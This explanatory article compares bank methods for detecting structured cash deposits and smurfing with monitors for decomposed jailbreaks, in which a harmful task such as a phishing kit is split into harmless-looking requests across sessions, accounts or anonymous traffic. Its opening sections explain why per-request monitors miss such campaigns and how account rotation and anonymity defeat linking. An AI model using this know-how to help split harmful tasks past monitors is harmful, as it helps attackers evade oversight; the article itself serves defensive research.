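# Can methods for detecting split bank deposits catch harmful AI requests split across anonymous traffic?

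## Two ways of splitting a forbidden whole into permitted parts

Banks in the United States must report any cash deposit of more than $10,000 to the government, and people who want to avoid these reports split a large sum into several smaller deposits. People can use a similar method with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain tasks, but users can break a forbidden task into questions that look harmless. Banks have looked for split deposits for decades, while most systems for detecting split AI requests date from 2025 and 2026. The designers of these newer systems often have less information to work with, because a bank usually knows the name attached to a deposit and an AI company may not have a name for a request.

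A single cash deposit of $60,000 triggers a report, but eight deposits of $7,500 on different days do not, because each is below the reporting threshold. Splitting a sum into smaller transactions to avoid a reporting requirement is called structuring. Structuring through several people or accounts, such as eight acquaintances who deposit $7,500 each, is called smurfing. The US legal definition of structuring, as quoted in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, covers both, since it includes a person acting alone or with others, at one bank or several, on one day or many.

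The deposits are an offence because of their purpose. A restaurant that banks $7,500 of takings every Friday makes the same eight deposits and breaks no law. FFIEC cautions against assuming structuring even when a customer deposits $9,900 on a Monday and another $9,900 on the Wednesday; the bank should first look at the account's history and the customer's circumstances. A bank can also file every cash report correctly and still have a structurer among its customers. Under *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, a bank need not add up deposits from different business days for the cash report, but they still count as structuring if the customer spaced them out to avoid the report.

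The AI counterpart is the decomposed jailbreak. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse, and a decomposed one does so by splitting the forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, then combining the answers. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses the example of a phishing kit, the materials a fraudster uses to trick people into giving up their passwords. In outline, the kit consists of a login page, an email and a link. Web developers and office staff routinely ask for such things, so a model has little reason to refuse any one of these requests. The harm arises when one person puts the three answers together.

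Each of these requests is a fragment, and so is each $7,500 deposit. All the fragments that serve one hidden purpose make up a campaign. An AI campaign can be quite short. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, contains 253 harmful tasks, which a language model split into three to nine subtasks each, with an average of six.

### A check on one event at a time

The cash threshold and the model's refusal share a weakness, and the formal description in *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits both. Suppose a check judges each input alone, and returns "unsafe" for a whole task but "safe" for each of its fragments *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. If the answers to all *n* fragments contain enough to carry out the task, the whole task gets through even though the check worked as designed every time. The same description fits the eight deposits if the verdicts are "report" and "no report".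 A monitor that judges each request or conversation alone is called stateless.

A better stateless monitor would not solve the problem, because innocent people ask for the same fragments. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that blocking such a request may turn away an ordinary user, while allowing it may give an attacker a necessary piece. The monitor cannot tell from the request alone which of them sent it.

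Isak and Dressman measured how much the splitting helps. They gave nine models two harmful tasks, the phishing kit and a physical weapon, in three forms: all the parts in one prompt, the parts one after another in a single conversation, and each part in a fresh session. An AI grader scored the recombined pieces against a checklist of what the finished article needs, and a run counted as a success if it met half the checklist. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate rose from 18.7% for the single prompt to 26% for the single conversation and 37.4% for the separate sessions. Refusals also became rarer among the runs that failed. The average covers only two tasks, and two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise. Still, the parts were the same in all three forms, and the main difference was how much of the task the model had in context at once.

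### Linking comes before adding up

The obvious remedy is a stateful monitor, which judges each request in light of earlier ones. This takes two steps. Linking means deciding that two events belong to the same actor or purpose. Aggregation means combining linked events into one total or body of evidence and judging that. With cash, aggregation is addition, so eight deposits of $7,500 count as $60,000. With AI requests, it is closer to checking off a list. Sun, Zhao and colleagues use a model in which a harmful task requires a set of capabilities, each answer adds to those the attacker has, and the attacker succeeds once they have the whole set.

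In both cases, someone has to decide which events to count together before computing a total. Suppose the eight deposits arrive under eight names. If one person is behind them all and the bank fails to connect them, it gets eight totals of $7,500 and raises no alarm. If the bank links deposits too readily, it may combine those of eight unrelated shopkeepers into a suspicious $60,000 total. Better arithmetic can't fix either error, because the wrong deposits were grouped before the adding began. Likewise, a harmful AI campaign can pass undetected when its requests are split across several histories, and innocent users can look dangerous when their requests are merged.

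Sun, Zhao and colleagues imagine two worlds in which three accounts send an AI service requests A, B and C, whose answers together complete a harmful task. In the first world, the accounts belong to three strangers, while in the second they belong to one person, who combines the answers outside the service. The texts, accounts and timing are identical in both worlds, so a monitor that relies on these records must act the same way in each. It will either turn away an innocent user in the first or let the campaign finish in the second. Only outside information could distinguish the two worlds, such as reliable proof that one person owns all three accounts. The example is deliberately simplified. Real traffic often reveals more, and the paper acknowledges that repeated accounts, timing and similar requests can make some groups look connected.

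Detecting a split request can be fairly easy when its fragments are already linked. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* studies fragments that all arrive in the same context. Its split tasks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a lightweight monitor that judged the fragments cumulatively defended successfully 93% of the time. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) carry memory across conversations, but they tie it to a stable account or other identifier and acknowledge that attackers may rotate their accounts.

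Researchers score monitors by recall, the share of real campaigns that a monitor catches, and by false positive rate, the share of innocent events that it flags. Suppose a service handles 20 campaigns and 100,000 innocent requests in a day. A monitor that catches 16 of the campaigns and flags 500 of the innocent requests has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5% of requests. If it raises one alarm for each campaign caught and one for each innocent request flagged, only 16 of the day's 516 alarms, about 3%, would be for real campaigns.

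It also matters whether the false positive rate is counted per request, per conversation or per account. At 0.5% per request, an innocent user who sends 200 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. The same compounding makes a monitor look better against campaigns, because blocking any one necessary fragment stops the whole campaign. A monitor that blocked a fifth of all requests at random would stop about two thirds of five-fragment campaigns if the attackers did not try again, but no service could accept blocking that many requests. A falling attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

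### Four levels of identity

How hard it is to link events depends on the identifiers available. An identifier is anything that ties separate events to one actor, such as a verified name, an account, a payment card or a device. AI services differ widely in which identifiers they have, and four levels cover most of the range: a verified person, an unverified account, many accounts held by one actor, and no identifier at all.

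The verified person is the closest equivalent to a bank's customer. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check of a physical, government-issued photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie, but the company is introducing it only for "a few use cases". Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which governs access to certain products and models, an individual can verify only one account or organization. This helps with linking requests because a second verified account is hard to get, but users who fail the check keep the access they already had. A verified name also does not always stand for one person, since OpenAI may vet enterprise customers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, as organizations instead of checking people individually.

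An unverified account may require little more than an email address. It links the requests made through it but doesn't reliably reveal the person's other accounts. Many honest people have more than one, and OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* recommends separate accounts for work and private use. People can also use ChatGPT without an account, but they lose their old chat when they start a new one. These logged-out users are partway to having no identifier, although the company can still use signals such as the network address.

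The AI version of smurfing is one actor using many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes "hydra clusters", networks of fraudulent accounts through which commercial services resell access to Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at the same time, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). The customers in these cases wanted large numbers of answers to train rival models, not to assemble one forbidden task, but a network of that size could serve either purpose. Unlike in a simple smurfing scheme, a single resold account may also carry the requests of several unrelated customers, so grouping requests by account can split one actor's requests and merge those of others.

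Duck.ai, a chatbot service from the search company DuckDuckGo, probably comes closest to having no user identifier at all. According to *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, DuckDuckGo removes personal metadata such as the network address before it passes a prompt to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, so every request appears to come from DuckDuckGo. The *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* states that nobody, including DuckDuckGo, can tell who submitted a prompt. The providers also agree to delete prompts and answers immediately after replying. Deletion may hinder a stateful monitor as much as anonymity does, because it removes the history of requests. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic being allowed to keep chats where necessary to combat malicious use. The turns of one conversation also still reach the model together, because it needs the earlier ones to answer the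 later ones.

*ZK API Usage Credits*, an undeployed design proposed on a research forum, would go further. In its example, a user deposits 100 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) and makes 500 requests. The provider can confirm that each request is paid for but cannot link it to the depositor or to the other 499 requests.

An untraceable stream is the extreme case of missing identifiers. It mixes requests from many users in arrival order, with no reliable account, session or network address attached. TwinGate assumes such a stream. Its abstract presents this as the condition of real deployments, but the body of the paper calls it a worst-case scenario. The second description is better, since Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* that the industry norm is still to make users register before they get full access.

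Without identifiers, a provider has to link conversations mainly by their text. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text and lets a computer measure how similar it is to another. Pham and colleagues used embeddings of 3,072 numbers to test whether a provider could match anonymous conversations to users it already knew. They allowed the method to wrongly match up to 10% of the users who were not in the provider's records. At that setting, it correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in a set of about 30 people working with coding agents, and for up to 10% in sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 general chatbot users. Software that rewrote the prompts to hide personal details and style made almost no difference.

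Anonymous traffic can thus reveal more about its authors than the worst case assumes, but this is only mildly encouraging for catching campaigns. Collecting every fragment of a campaign is much harder than matching one conversation to its author, and an attacker can choose fragments on subjects with little in common, whose embeddings may then be dissimilar too.

Banks and financial investigators sum deposits by customer, search the graph of transfers for suspicious patterns, infer that several accounts have one owner, and check identities before opening an account. All of these methods rely on some kind of identifier, though some rely on it more than others. It is unclear which of them still work on AI requests when the accounts are false or shared, and whether any of them works on a stream with no accounts at all.

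## The United States cash-reporting rule: adding up deposits by person and day

Adding up deposits is the simplest of the bank methods, and US law sets out how to do it. The federal regulation *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* (eCFR) requires banks to file a currency transaction report, or cash report for short, with FinCEN for cash deposits and withdrawals above $10,000. The report doesn't delay the deposit, and it isn't an accusation against the customer. It gives investigators the name, address and taxpayer number of the person who brought the cash, and identifies anyone that person was acting for.

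The Treasury introduced the $10,000 threshold in 1972. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog, GAO, dates the duty to aggregate to 1987, when the Treasury added it to deal with structuring. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are "by or on behalf of" the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a $7,500 deposit and a $7,500 withdrawal on the same day do not count as $15,000.

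Most of the rule concerns aggregation, since it sets the period, the amount and the branches that count. It addresses linking deposits to the same person only by referring to the bank's "knowledge", and it does not specify how a bank should acquire that knowledge.

### Three ways to deposit $60,000

The customer splitting $60,000 into eight deposits of $7,500 might make two of them on the same day, at two branches of the same bank. Neither deposit exceeds $10,000, but the rule treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution, so the day's total is $15,000. The bank must file a cash report if it knows that both deposits came from the same person, which is easy to establish when both went into the same account.

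Adding up cash payments can be harder when a business works through agents. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* describes a customer who gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of one money transmitter on the same day, to be wired to the same recipient. Neither agent knows about the payment to the other, but the transmitter knows about both. As the rule is worded, that knowledge means the transmitter must report the $14,000 total, though neither payment would be reportable alone.

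Now suppose the customer makes one deposit on each of eight business days. No daily total requires a cash report, and because the sum starts again from zero each business day, the customer can stay under the threshold indefinitely. The rule counts cash deposited at night or over a weekend as received on the next business day, so a customer who used the night deposit box on Saturday and went to the counter on Monday would have a Monday total of $15,000, which is over the threshold.

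Only a suspicious activity report can cover this pattern. A bank files one when it has grounds to suspect certain kinds of wrongdoing, including evasion of the cash report. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking regulators, the duty applies to transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000. The one-day limit does not apply, and each of the eight deposits meets the $5,000 threshold by itself. But the bank has to notice the series and have some reason to think that the customer designed it to avoid a report.

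In the last arrangement, eight acquaintances use eight separate accounts. If they all paid into the organizer's account on the same day, the bank would have to add the deposits together once it knew they were made on the organizer's behalf. When the accounts are separate, the bank has much less evidence that the deposits are connected. BankersOnline's *Aggregation BSA Thresholds* (2006), a question-and-answer page for bank staff, says that a bank does not add together cash deposits made by three people into three accounts with different owners.

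All eight deposits are on behalf of one person. If the bank knew this and the deposits were made on the same day, it would have to report the $60,000 total to the government. But an ordinary account record doesn't show that its owner is depositing money for someone else, and a single deposit of $7,500 in each account gives the bank little reason to file a suspicious activity report. Someone has to link the accounts, for example by searching the graph of later transfers for a point where the money comes together again. If the acquaintances use eight different banks, no bank has two deposits to compare.

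Banks can also combine too many transactions. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large cash reports combining unrelated parties were of no use to them, and some filing institutions found the aggregation requirements unclear. BankersOnline, for example, advises banks not to add together the cash of three separate corporations just because one person owns them all, but still to watch their combined activity for transactions that seem related. The bank then groups the same deposits in two ways, strictly for the automatic report and more loosely to look for suspicious activity.

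### Identity comes before the sum

A bank can add up deposits by person only because it identifies its customers before it takes their money. Under the customer identification rule for banks, 31 CFR 1020.220, a bank normally collects an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. It must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

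For a cash report, the bank must also verify the identity of the person at the counter and record how it did so. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) prohibits the bank from simply writing "known customer" on the report.

Another regulation, 31 CFR 1010.415, covers smaller cash transactions. When someone uses between $3,000 and $10,000 in cash to buy a cashier's cheque, a money order or traveller's cheques, the bank must verify the buyer's identity and record the details. If the bank knows that one person made several purchases on the same day, it treats them as a single purchase. It must keep the records for five years, but it doesn't automatically send them to the government. An investigator who later becomes interested in someone can use them to reconstruct a series of purchases that nobody noticed at the time.

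These checks establish who opened an account or bought a cheque, but not whose money it was. The eight acquaintances would pass them all under their real names, just as people who lent out verified AI accounts would pass an AI company's checks. When the customer is a company, the bank has to look for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN proposed changes to these requirements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), the rule would specify what a bank must find out about each beneficial owner and make permanent an exemption from identifying the owners again whenever an existing business customer opens another account. The exemption saves banks work, but they might take longer to discover a change of ownership that happens between account openings.

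### How intent to evade became the offence

U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to cause a bank not to file a report "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The matching regulation, Code of Federal Regulations' *§1010.314 Structured transactions*, also forbids assisting in structuring for that purpose, so acquaintances who knowingly help to evade the report commit an offence too. The maximum sentence in FindLaw's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. Someone who splits $60,000 of drug money could therefore face the longer sentence.

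In January 1994, the Supreme Court decided in *Ratzlaf v. United States* how much a structurer has to know to be convicted. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. Staff told him they would have to report a cash payment of that size but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. They lent him a limousine, and he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different local bank.

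Ratzlaf knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. But the law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the Court held, five to four, that this required prosecutors to prove he also knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that splitting up cash is not always sinister. One of her examples was a business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. The dissenting justices thought Congress had required only an intent to evade the report.

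In September 1994, months after the ruling, Congress sided with the dissenters by giving structuring its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and set out to evade it, but they no longer have to prove that the defendant knew that doing so was a crime. Ginsburg's business owner would now be guilty even if she had earned all the money legally.

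A bank has to infer the intent to evade from the circumstances, such as a customer taking back part of the cash on hearing that the teller has to fill in a form. Ratzlaf's case also shows the limits of identity checks. Under the present rule on cheque purchases, a bank that sold him a cheque for $3,000 or more would have to record his identity, but each bank would still see only one cheque.

### When a near-threshold deposit needs a report

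In October 2025, FinCEN and the other agencies tried to discourage banks from reporting everything that looks like structuring, which is the safe course if a bank can't see the purpose directly. They explained in the *Frequently Asked Questions* that a transaction at or near $10,000, or even a series of them by the same person, does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to evade the cash report. Eight deposits of $7,500 would not be enough without some further sign of that intent.

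The answers did not change the law, and banks may keep monitoring transactions with automated systems. Software can flag near-threshold deposits for review, but the bank has no duty to report them unless it has some information about their purpose. The agencies also confirmed that a bank need not document why it decided against filing a report, or conduct a separate review after filing one to see whether the activity has continued.

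Treasury officials justified the answers by pointing to the burden of unhelpful reports. John Hurley, the under secretary responsible for financial intelligence, warned in the announcement from FinCEN (2025) against "overwhelming the system with noise". According to *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, he also called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money on structuring reports about legitimate businesses. This is good evidence that officials see false alarms as a serious problem, but Hurley's remarks include no false positive rate. Asking for more evidence of purpose should spare some restaurants and shops but also miss some careful structurers.

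The suspicious activity report is also slow. A bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects facts that call for a report, and up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. By then all eight deposits may be in the account. An investigator can still follow the money afterwards, but an AI company trying to stop a harmful task would have to act before it gave the answer that completes the task.

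### How useful the reports are

The House Financial Services Committee (2026), citing FinCEN's figures in a letter to the agency, put the 2025 totals at about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Over some 250 business days, that is about 86,000 cash reports and 19,000 suspicious activity reports a day.

Law enforcement agencies look at few of the cash reports. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and GAO found that agencies accessed about 5.4% of these through FinCEN's search portal during that period. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems. Counting both routes, GAO found that agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports in 2023.

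A bank files a cash report because of the amount and claims nothing about the customer, so the 95% figure isn't a false-alarm rate. An unread report takes the bank some work and reduces the customer's privacy, but it may still be worth having if an investigator needs it years later. Whether this justifies 167 million reports is a separate question. GAO recommended that FinCEN take steps to reduce the number of reports that nobody uses, and FinCEN agreed.

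Figures from the IRS, the federal tax agency, make the reports look more valuable. In nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, the main subject had cash reports on file, and in nearly 80% there were suspicious activity reports. Only 11.7% of investigations began directly with a report from a financial institution. The reports thus seem to help more with building a case against someone already under investigation than with finding a new suspect. Even this is uncertain, because the owner of a busy cash business would probably have cash reports on file whether or not they had committed a crime. The percentages also don't measure how many cases would have failed without the reports.

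The evidence on suspicious activity reports is thinner. The House Financial Services Committee stated that 4% of these reports lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, but it took this number from a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. Even an exact figure would not measure false alarms, because investigators may use a report without contacting the bank again, or may lack the time to pursue an accurate one.

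None of these figures gives the system's recall either. Calculating it would require knowing how many structurers no bank ever reported. FinCEN acknowledges in its 2026 proposal for bank compliance programmes that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. After half a century of cash reports, there are still no official recall and false positive rates to compare with those that AI researchers report for their monitors.

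### Moving the threshold

Inflation has made the $10,000 threshold much stricter than it was in 1972. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. At the 2023 level, our customer could deposit the whole $60,000 at once without a report.

Two bills in Congress propose a smaller increase, to $30,000. PolicyRisk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* summarizes the House bill, and McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) covers the Senate's STREAMLINE Act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also been considering higher thresholds that would depend partly on how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A long-standing restaurant owner would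 then have a higher threshold than someone who opened an account last week. None of these plans had changed the general threshold by late 2026.

Near the Mexican border, FinCEN has gone in the opposite direction. According to PolicyRisk, an order that ran from March to September 2026 required money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, in certain counties and postcodes to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more and check the customer's identity each time. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a requirement with the same threshold for certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico that September.

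A lower reporting threshold forces a launderer to split money into more transactions. Under the proposed limit, two deposits of $30,000 on different days would move $60,000 without a cash report. The present limit requires at least six deposits of $10,000, and a $1,000 limit like the one at the border would require at least 61 transactions. A longer series takes more effort and gives staff more opportunities to notice it, but a lower limit produces far more reports about people who have done nothing wrong.

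A lower threshold would do less about the eight acquaintances, because the government would simply receive eight reports in eight names.

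## Searching a bank's ledger for the shape of smurfing

The organizer eventually wants the money back from the eight acquaintances. If they send it on by bank transfer, all eight transfers lead to the same place. A bank can search for this pattern without knowing how the account holders are related.

To search for smurfing, the bank treats its ledger as a graph, in which each account is a point, or node, and each transfer is a line, or edge, from the sender to the recipient. In *Smurf-Based Anti-money Laundering in Time-Evolving Transaction Networks*, Starnini, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2021) write an edge as (*i*, *j*, *w*, *t*), meaning that account *i* sent the amount *w* to account *j* at time *t*. Two accounts can have many edges between them, one for each payment.

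The standard form of smurfing has three layers in this graph. One source account pays several intermediaries, who pay one destination account and have little reason to pay each other. Researchers call this small pattern, or motif, scatter-gather. The intermediaries are money mules, people who receive criminal money and pass it on, sometimes without knowing what their accounts are used for. In the related gather-scatter motif, several accounts pay one account, which then pays several others.

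If the organizer hands out banknotes, the ledger contains only the second half of the scatter-gather motif, because a cash deposit has no sending account. Searches for the full motif therefore suit a later stage, when the money is already in the banking system. Transfers don't trigger cash reports, but splitting them can still help a launderer avoid a bank's own alert rules. According to *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025), these rules often check the payments between each pair of accounts separately, without adding up what one source sent to all its mules.

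### A database join instead of a pattern search

The obvious method is to search the ledger for every occurrence of the motif. This is a version of the subgraph isomorphism problem, and it can be extremely slow. A brute-force search for a motif of *k* accounts in a ledger of *n* accounts checks on the order of *n*ᵏ combinations. For six accounts among 31 million, that is about 10⁴⁵. Better algorithms skip most of these combinations, but the bank doesn't know how many mules to look for, so it has to repeat the search for each possible number.

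Starnini and colleagues, at the ISI Foundation in Turin and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, instead use the fact that launderers tend to move money on quickly. They look for motifs with fewer than 20 accounts in which all transfers happen within a short period, such as three days.

The search first shrinks the ledger by deleting transfers below a minimum amount and accounts with more than 50 senders or more than 50 recipients, which usually belong to companies with many employees or business partners. It also requires at least one cross-border transfer in every two-step path. In the data for November 2020, these filters cut the number of accounts from 18 million to 21,000 and left 46,000 transfers. The accounts deleted for having too many senders or recipients made up only 0.2% of all accounts but took part in almost half of the transfers.

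The next step is a join, a standard database operation that matches rows with a value in common. Here it pairs transfers where the recipient of one is the sender of the other and both fall within the time window. "S paid A on Monday" and "A paid T on Tuesday" combine into the path S → A → T. If S also reached T through B, C and D, grouping the four paths by their shared start and end gives the whole scatter-gather motif. Grouping paths by their middle account gives gather-scatter motifs. Neither grouping requires specifying the number of mules in advance.

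The join does not test the condition that mules should not pay each other. Starnini and colleagues check this afterwards, and found that most of the candidates met it anyway. They then discard motifs that carry too little money in total, or in which the amount leaving the middle accounts differs too much from the amount that entered. An account that received €50,000 and passed on €200 would probably be excluded at this step. The exact thresholds are secret for security reasons.

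The time window makes the join practical, but it removes little data by itself, because 85% of consecutive transfers involving the same parties happen within seven days of each other. Most of the reduction comes from the filters, which a launderer can evade by keeping each transfer below the minimum amount or by never sending money across a border. If our eight acquaintances and the organizer all bank in the same country, the search will miss them.

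### Testing the search on 184 million transfers

Starnini and colleagues tested the method on anonymized wire transfers from a major Italian bank. The data covered 184 million transfers among 31 million accounts from August 2020 to January 2021. For comparison, they ran ISMAGS, an established algorithm for exact pattern searches, on several three-day windows. ISMAGS took more than an hour per window to find gather-scatter motifs with exactly three sources and three destinations. The join took less than 90 seconds to find every combination of one to six sources and one to six destinations.

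In one motif it found, an account received a large sum from Germany and distributed it among eight Italian accounts over the next couple of days. In another case, money went from Albania to Italy and on to Bosnia within a day.

The largest group of motifs had the bank's own customers in the middle, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary rules could catch some of these. Rules applied only to the bank's customers would miss almost everything in the other groups. One example is the U-turn, in which money leaves one customer's account, passes through an account at another bank, often abroad, and comes back to a different customer. In another large group, the bank only carried payments between customers of other banks.

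The study had no labels, meaning records of which accounts or transfers investigators had confirmed as criminal, so it could not show how many of these motifs involved money laundering or calculate recall or a false positive rate. The account that received money from Germany could belong to a launderer, or to a builder who was paid by a German client and then settled eight bills. Starnini and colleagues say that 75% to 99% of the alerts banks already receive are false alarms, but they give no comparable figure for their own method. The test is good evidence that a bank can run the search with little computing power, but it gives investigators very little reason to trust the results.

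### Scoring an account by the accounts around it

Deprez and colleagues take a more gradual approach with GARG-AML, which scores every account by how closely its surroundings resemble a smurfing motif. The score is based on the account's second-order neighbourhood, which consists of the account itself, its direct counterparties (the inner ring) and their other counterparties (the outer ring).

Suppose a source S pays four mules, A, B, C and D, who all pay a destination T. To score S, GARG-AML writes S's neighbourhood as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 where two accounts share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The rows and columns list S first, then the outer ring (here only T), then the inner ring (the mules). The basic version ignores the direction of payments, and all versions ignore their amounts and dates.

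| | S | T | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **T** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This order divides the matrix into blocks. In a pure smurfing motif, the upper-right block, which contains the links between the mules and the accounts at either end, is all ones. The upper-left block (links between the end accounts) and the lower-right block (links between mules) are all zeros.

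GARG-AML then computes the density of each block, the share of possible links that actually exist. It leaves out entries that are fixed in advance, such as the links from S to its own counterparties. With *n* accounts in the inner ring and *k* in the outer ring, the three densities are:

- *d*₁ = links within the outer ring, divided by the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible ones
- *d*₂ = links between the two rings, divided by the *kn* possible ones
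- *d*₃ = links within the inner ring, divided by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible ones

The score is the density that should be high minus a weighted average of the two that should be low:

score = *d*₂ − (*l*₁*d*₁ + *l*₃*d*₃) / (*l*₁ + *l*₃), where *l*₁ = *k*(*k* − 1) and *l*₃ = *n*(*n* − 1).

S ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 1 means a close match to smurfing. In the example, *n* = 4 and *k* = 1. All four possible links between the mules and T exist, so *d*₂ = 1. The outer ring has only one account, so no links are possible within it and its weight *l*₁ is 0. None of the six pairs of mules is linked, so *d*₃ = 0 and S = 1.

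Suppose A and B are flatmates, and A sends B half of the electricity bill. One of the six pairs of mules is now linked, so *d*₃ = 1/6 and the score of S falls to 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, which is still high enough to attract attention.

The payment has a much larger effect on the flatmates' scores. Before it, all six accounts scored 1. A mule scored the same as the source because its neighbourhood had the same structure, with S and T forming the inner ring and the other three mules forming the outer ring. The payment moves B into A's inner ring, where B has links to both S and T. For A, this gives *d*₁ = 0, *d*₂ = 4/6 and *d*₃ = 2/3, with weights *l*₁ = 2 and *l*₃ = 6. A and B, two of the four mules, therefore each score 2/3 − (6 × 2/3)/8, or about 0.17, which makes them look harmless.

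Ordinary shopping can hide the source as well. If each of the four mules had paid a different shop, instead of the flatmates sharing a bill, the outer ring would contain T and four shops. Only 8 of the 20 possible links between the rings would exist, so S would score 0.4, below the 0.5 cut-off Deprez and colleagues use to raise an alert.

Their software removes some of these distracting links before it computes any scores. It divides the network into communities of closely connected accounts and deletes the links between communities, mainly to save computing time. On one simulated dataset, this also deleted about a third of the laundering transfers, but only 4% of those in scatter-gather motifs.

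### How GARG-AML compares with its rivals

Deprez and colleagues first tested the method on 66 artificial networks that started with between 100 and 100,000 accounts. They planted smurfing motifs in three ways: cut off from the rest of the network, with new mule accounts placed between existing accounts, and with existing accounts in every role. They compared the method with FlowScope, which looks for dense flows through accounts that keep almost none of the money, and AutoAudit, which reorders the adjacency matrix of the whole network to reveal smurfing motifs.

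The table gives each method's average AUC-ROC, the probability that the method ranks a random laundering account above a random innocent one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Separate motif | New mules | Existing accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARG-AML score | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| GARG-AML with decision tree | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| FlowScope | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| AutoAudit | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

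The basic score works well when the mules do nothing except launder money, but is worse than guessing when they are existing accounts with other counterparties, which fits the example of the flatmates. A decision tree, a set of if-then rules learned from labelled accounts, does better because it also uses the scores of an account's neighbours. However, the comparison favours the tree because neither competing method learned from labels. AutoAudit's averages are probably also lower because the researchers scored runs that exceeded the time or memory limit as zero, and AutoAudit exceeded a limit on the largest networks.

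Other measures from this test are less informative. Of the accounts the decision tree flagged, 94% were part of a planted motif. But in the smallest networks, 40% to 74% of all accounts were part of one, so flagging accounts correctly was much easier than it would be in a bank.

The second test used two open datasets from an IBM simulator, in which virtual people and companies make payments through virtual banks. The larger dataset has about 2 million accounts and 176 million transfers. With accounts labelled as launderers if more than 10% of their transfers were criminal, the basic score had an AUC-ROC of only 0.55. Adding boosted trees, a combination of many small decision trees, raised it to 0.81. The best result, 0.97, came from GraphSAGE, a neural network that also received information on amounts, currencies and banks. Among the 1,000 accounts each method ranked as most suspicious, GraphSAGE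 found 480 launderers and the boosted trees found 24.

GARG-AML looks better on the tasks it was designed for. On the smaller dataset, the version with a decision tree ranked accounts in scatter-gather motifs about as well as GraphSAGE did. On the larger one, the basic score reached 0.91 for accounts whose transfers were more than 90% criminal, though there were very few such accounts. An investigator can also see from an account's three densities why it scored highly, which is much harder with a neural network.

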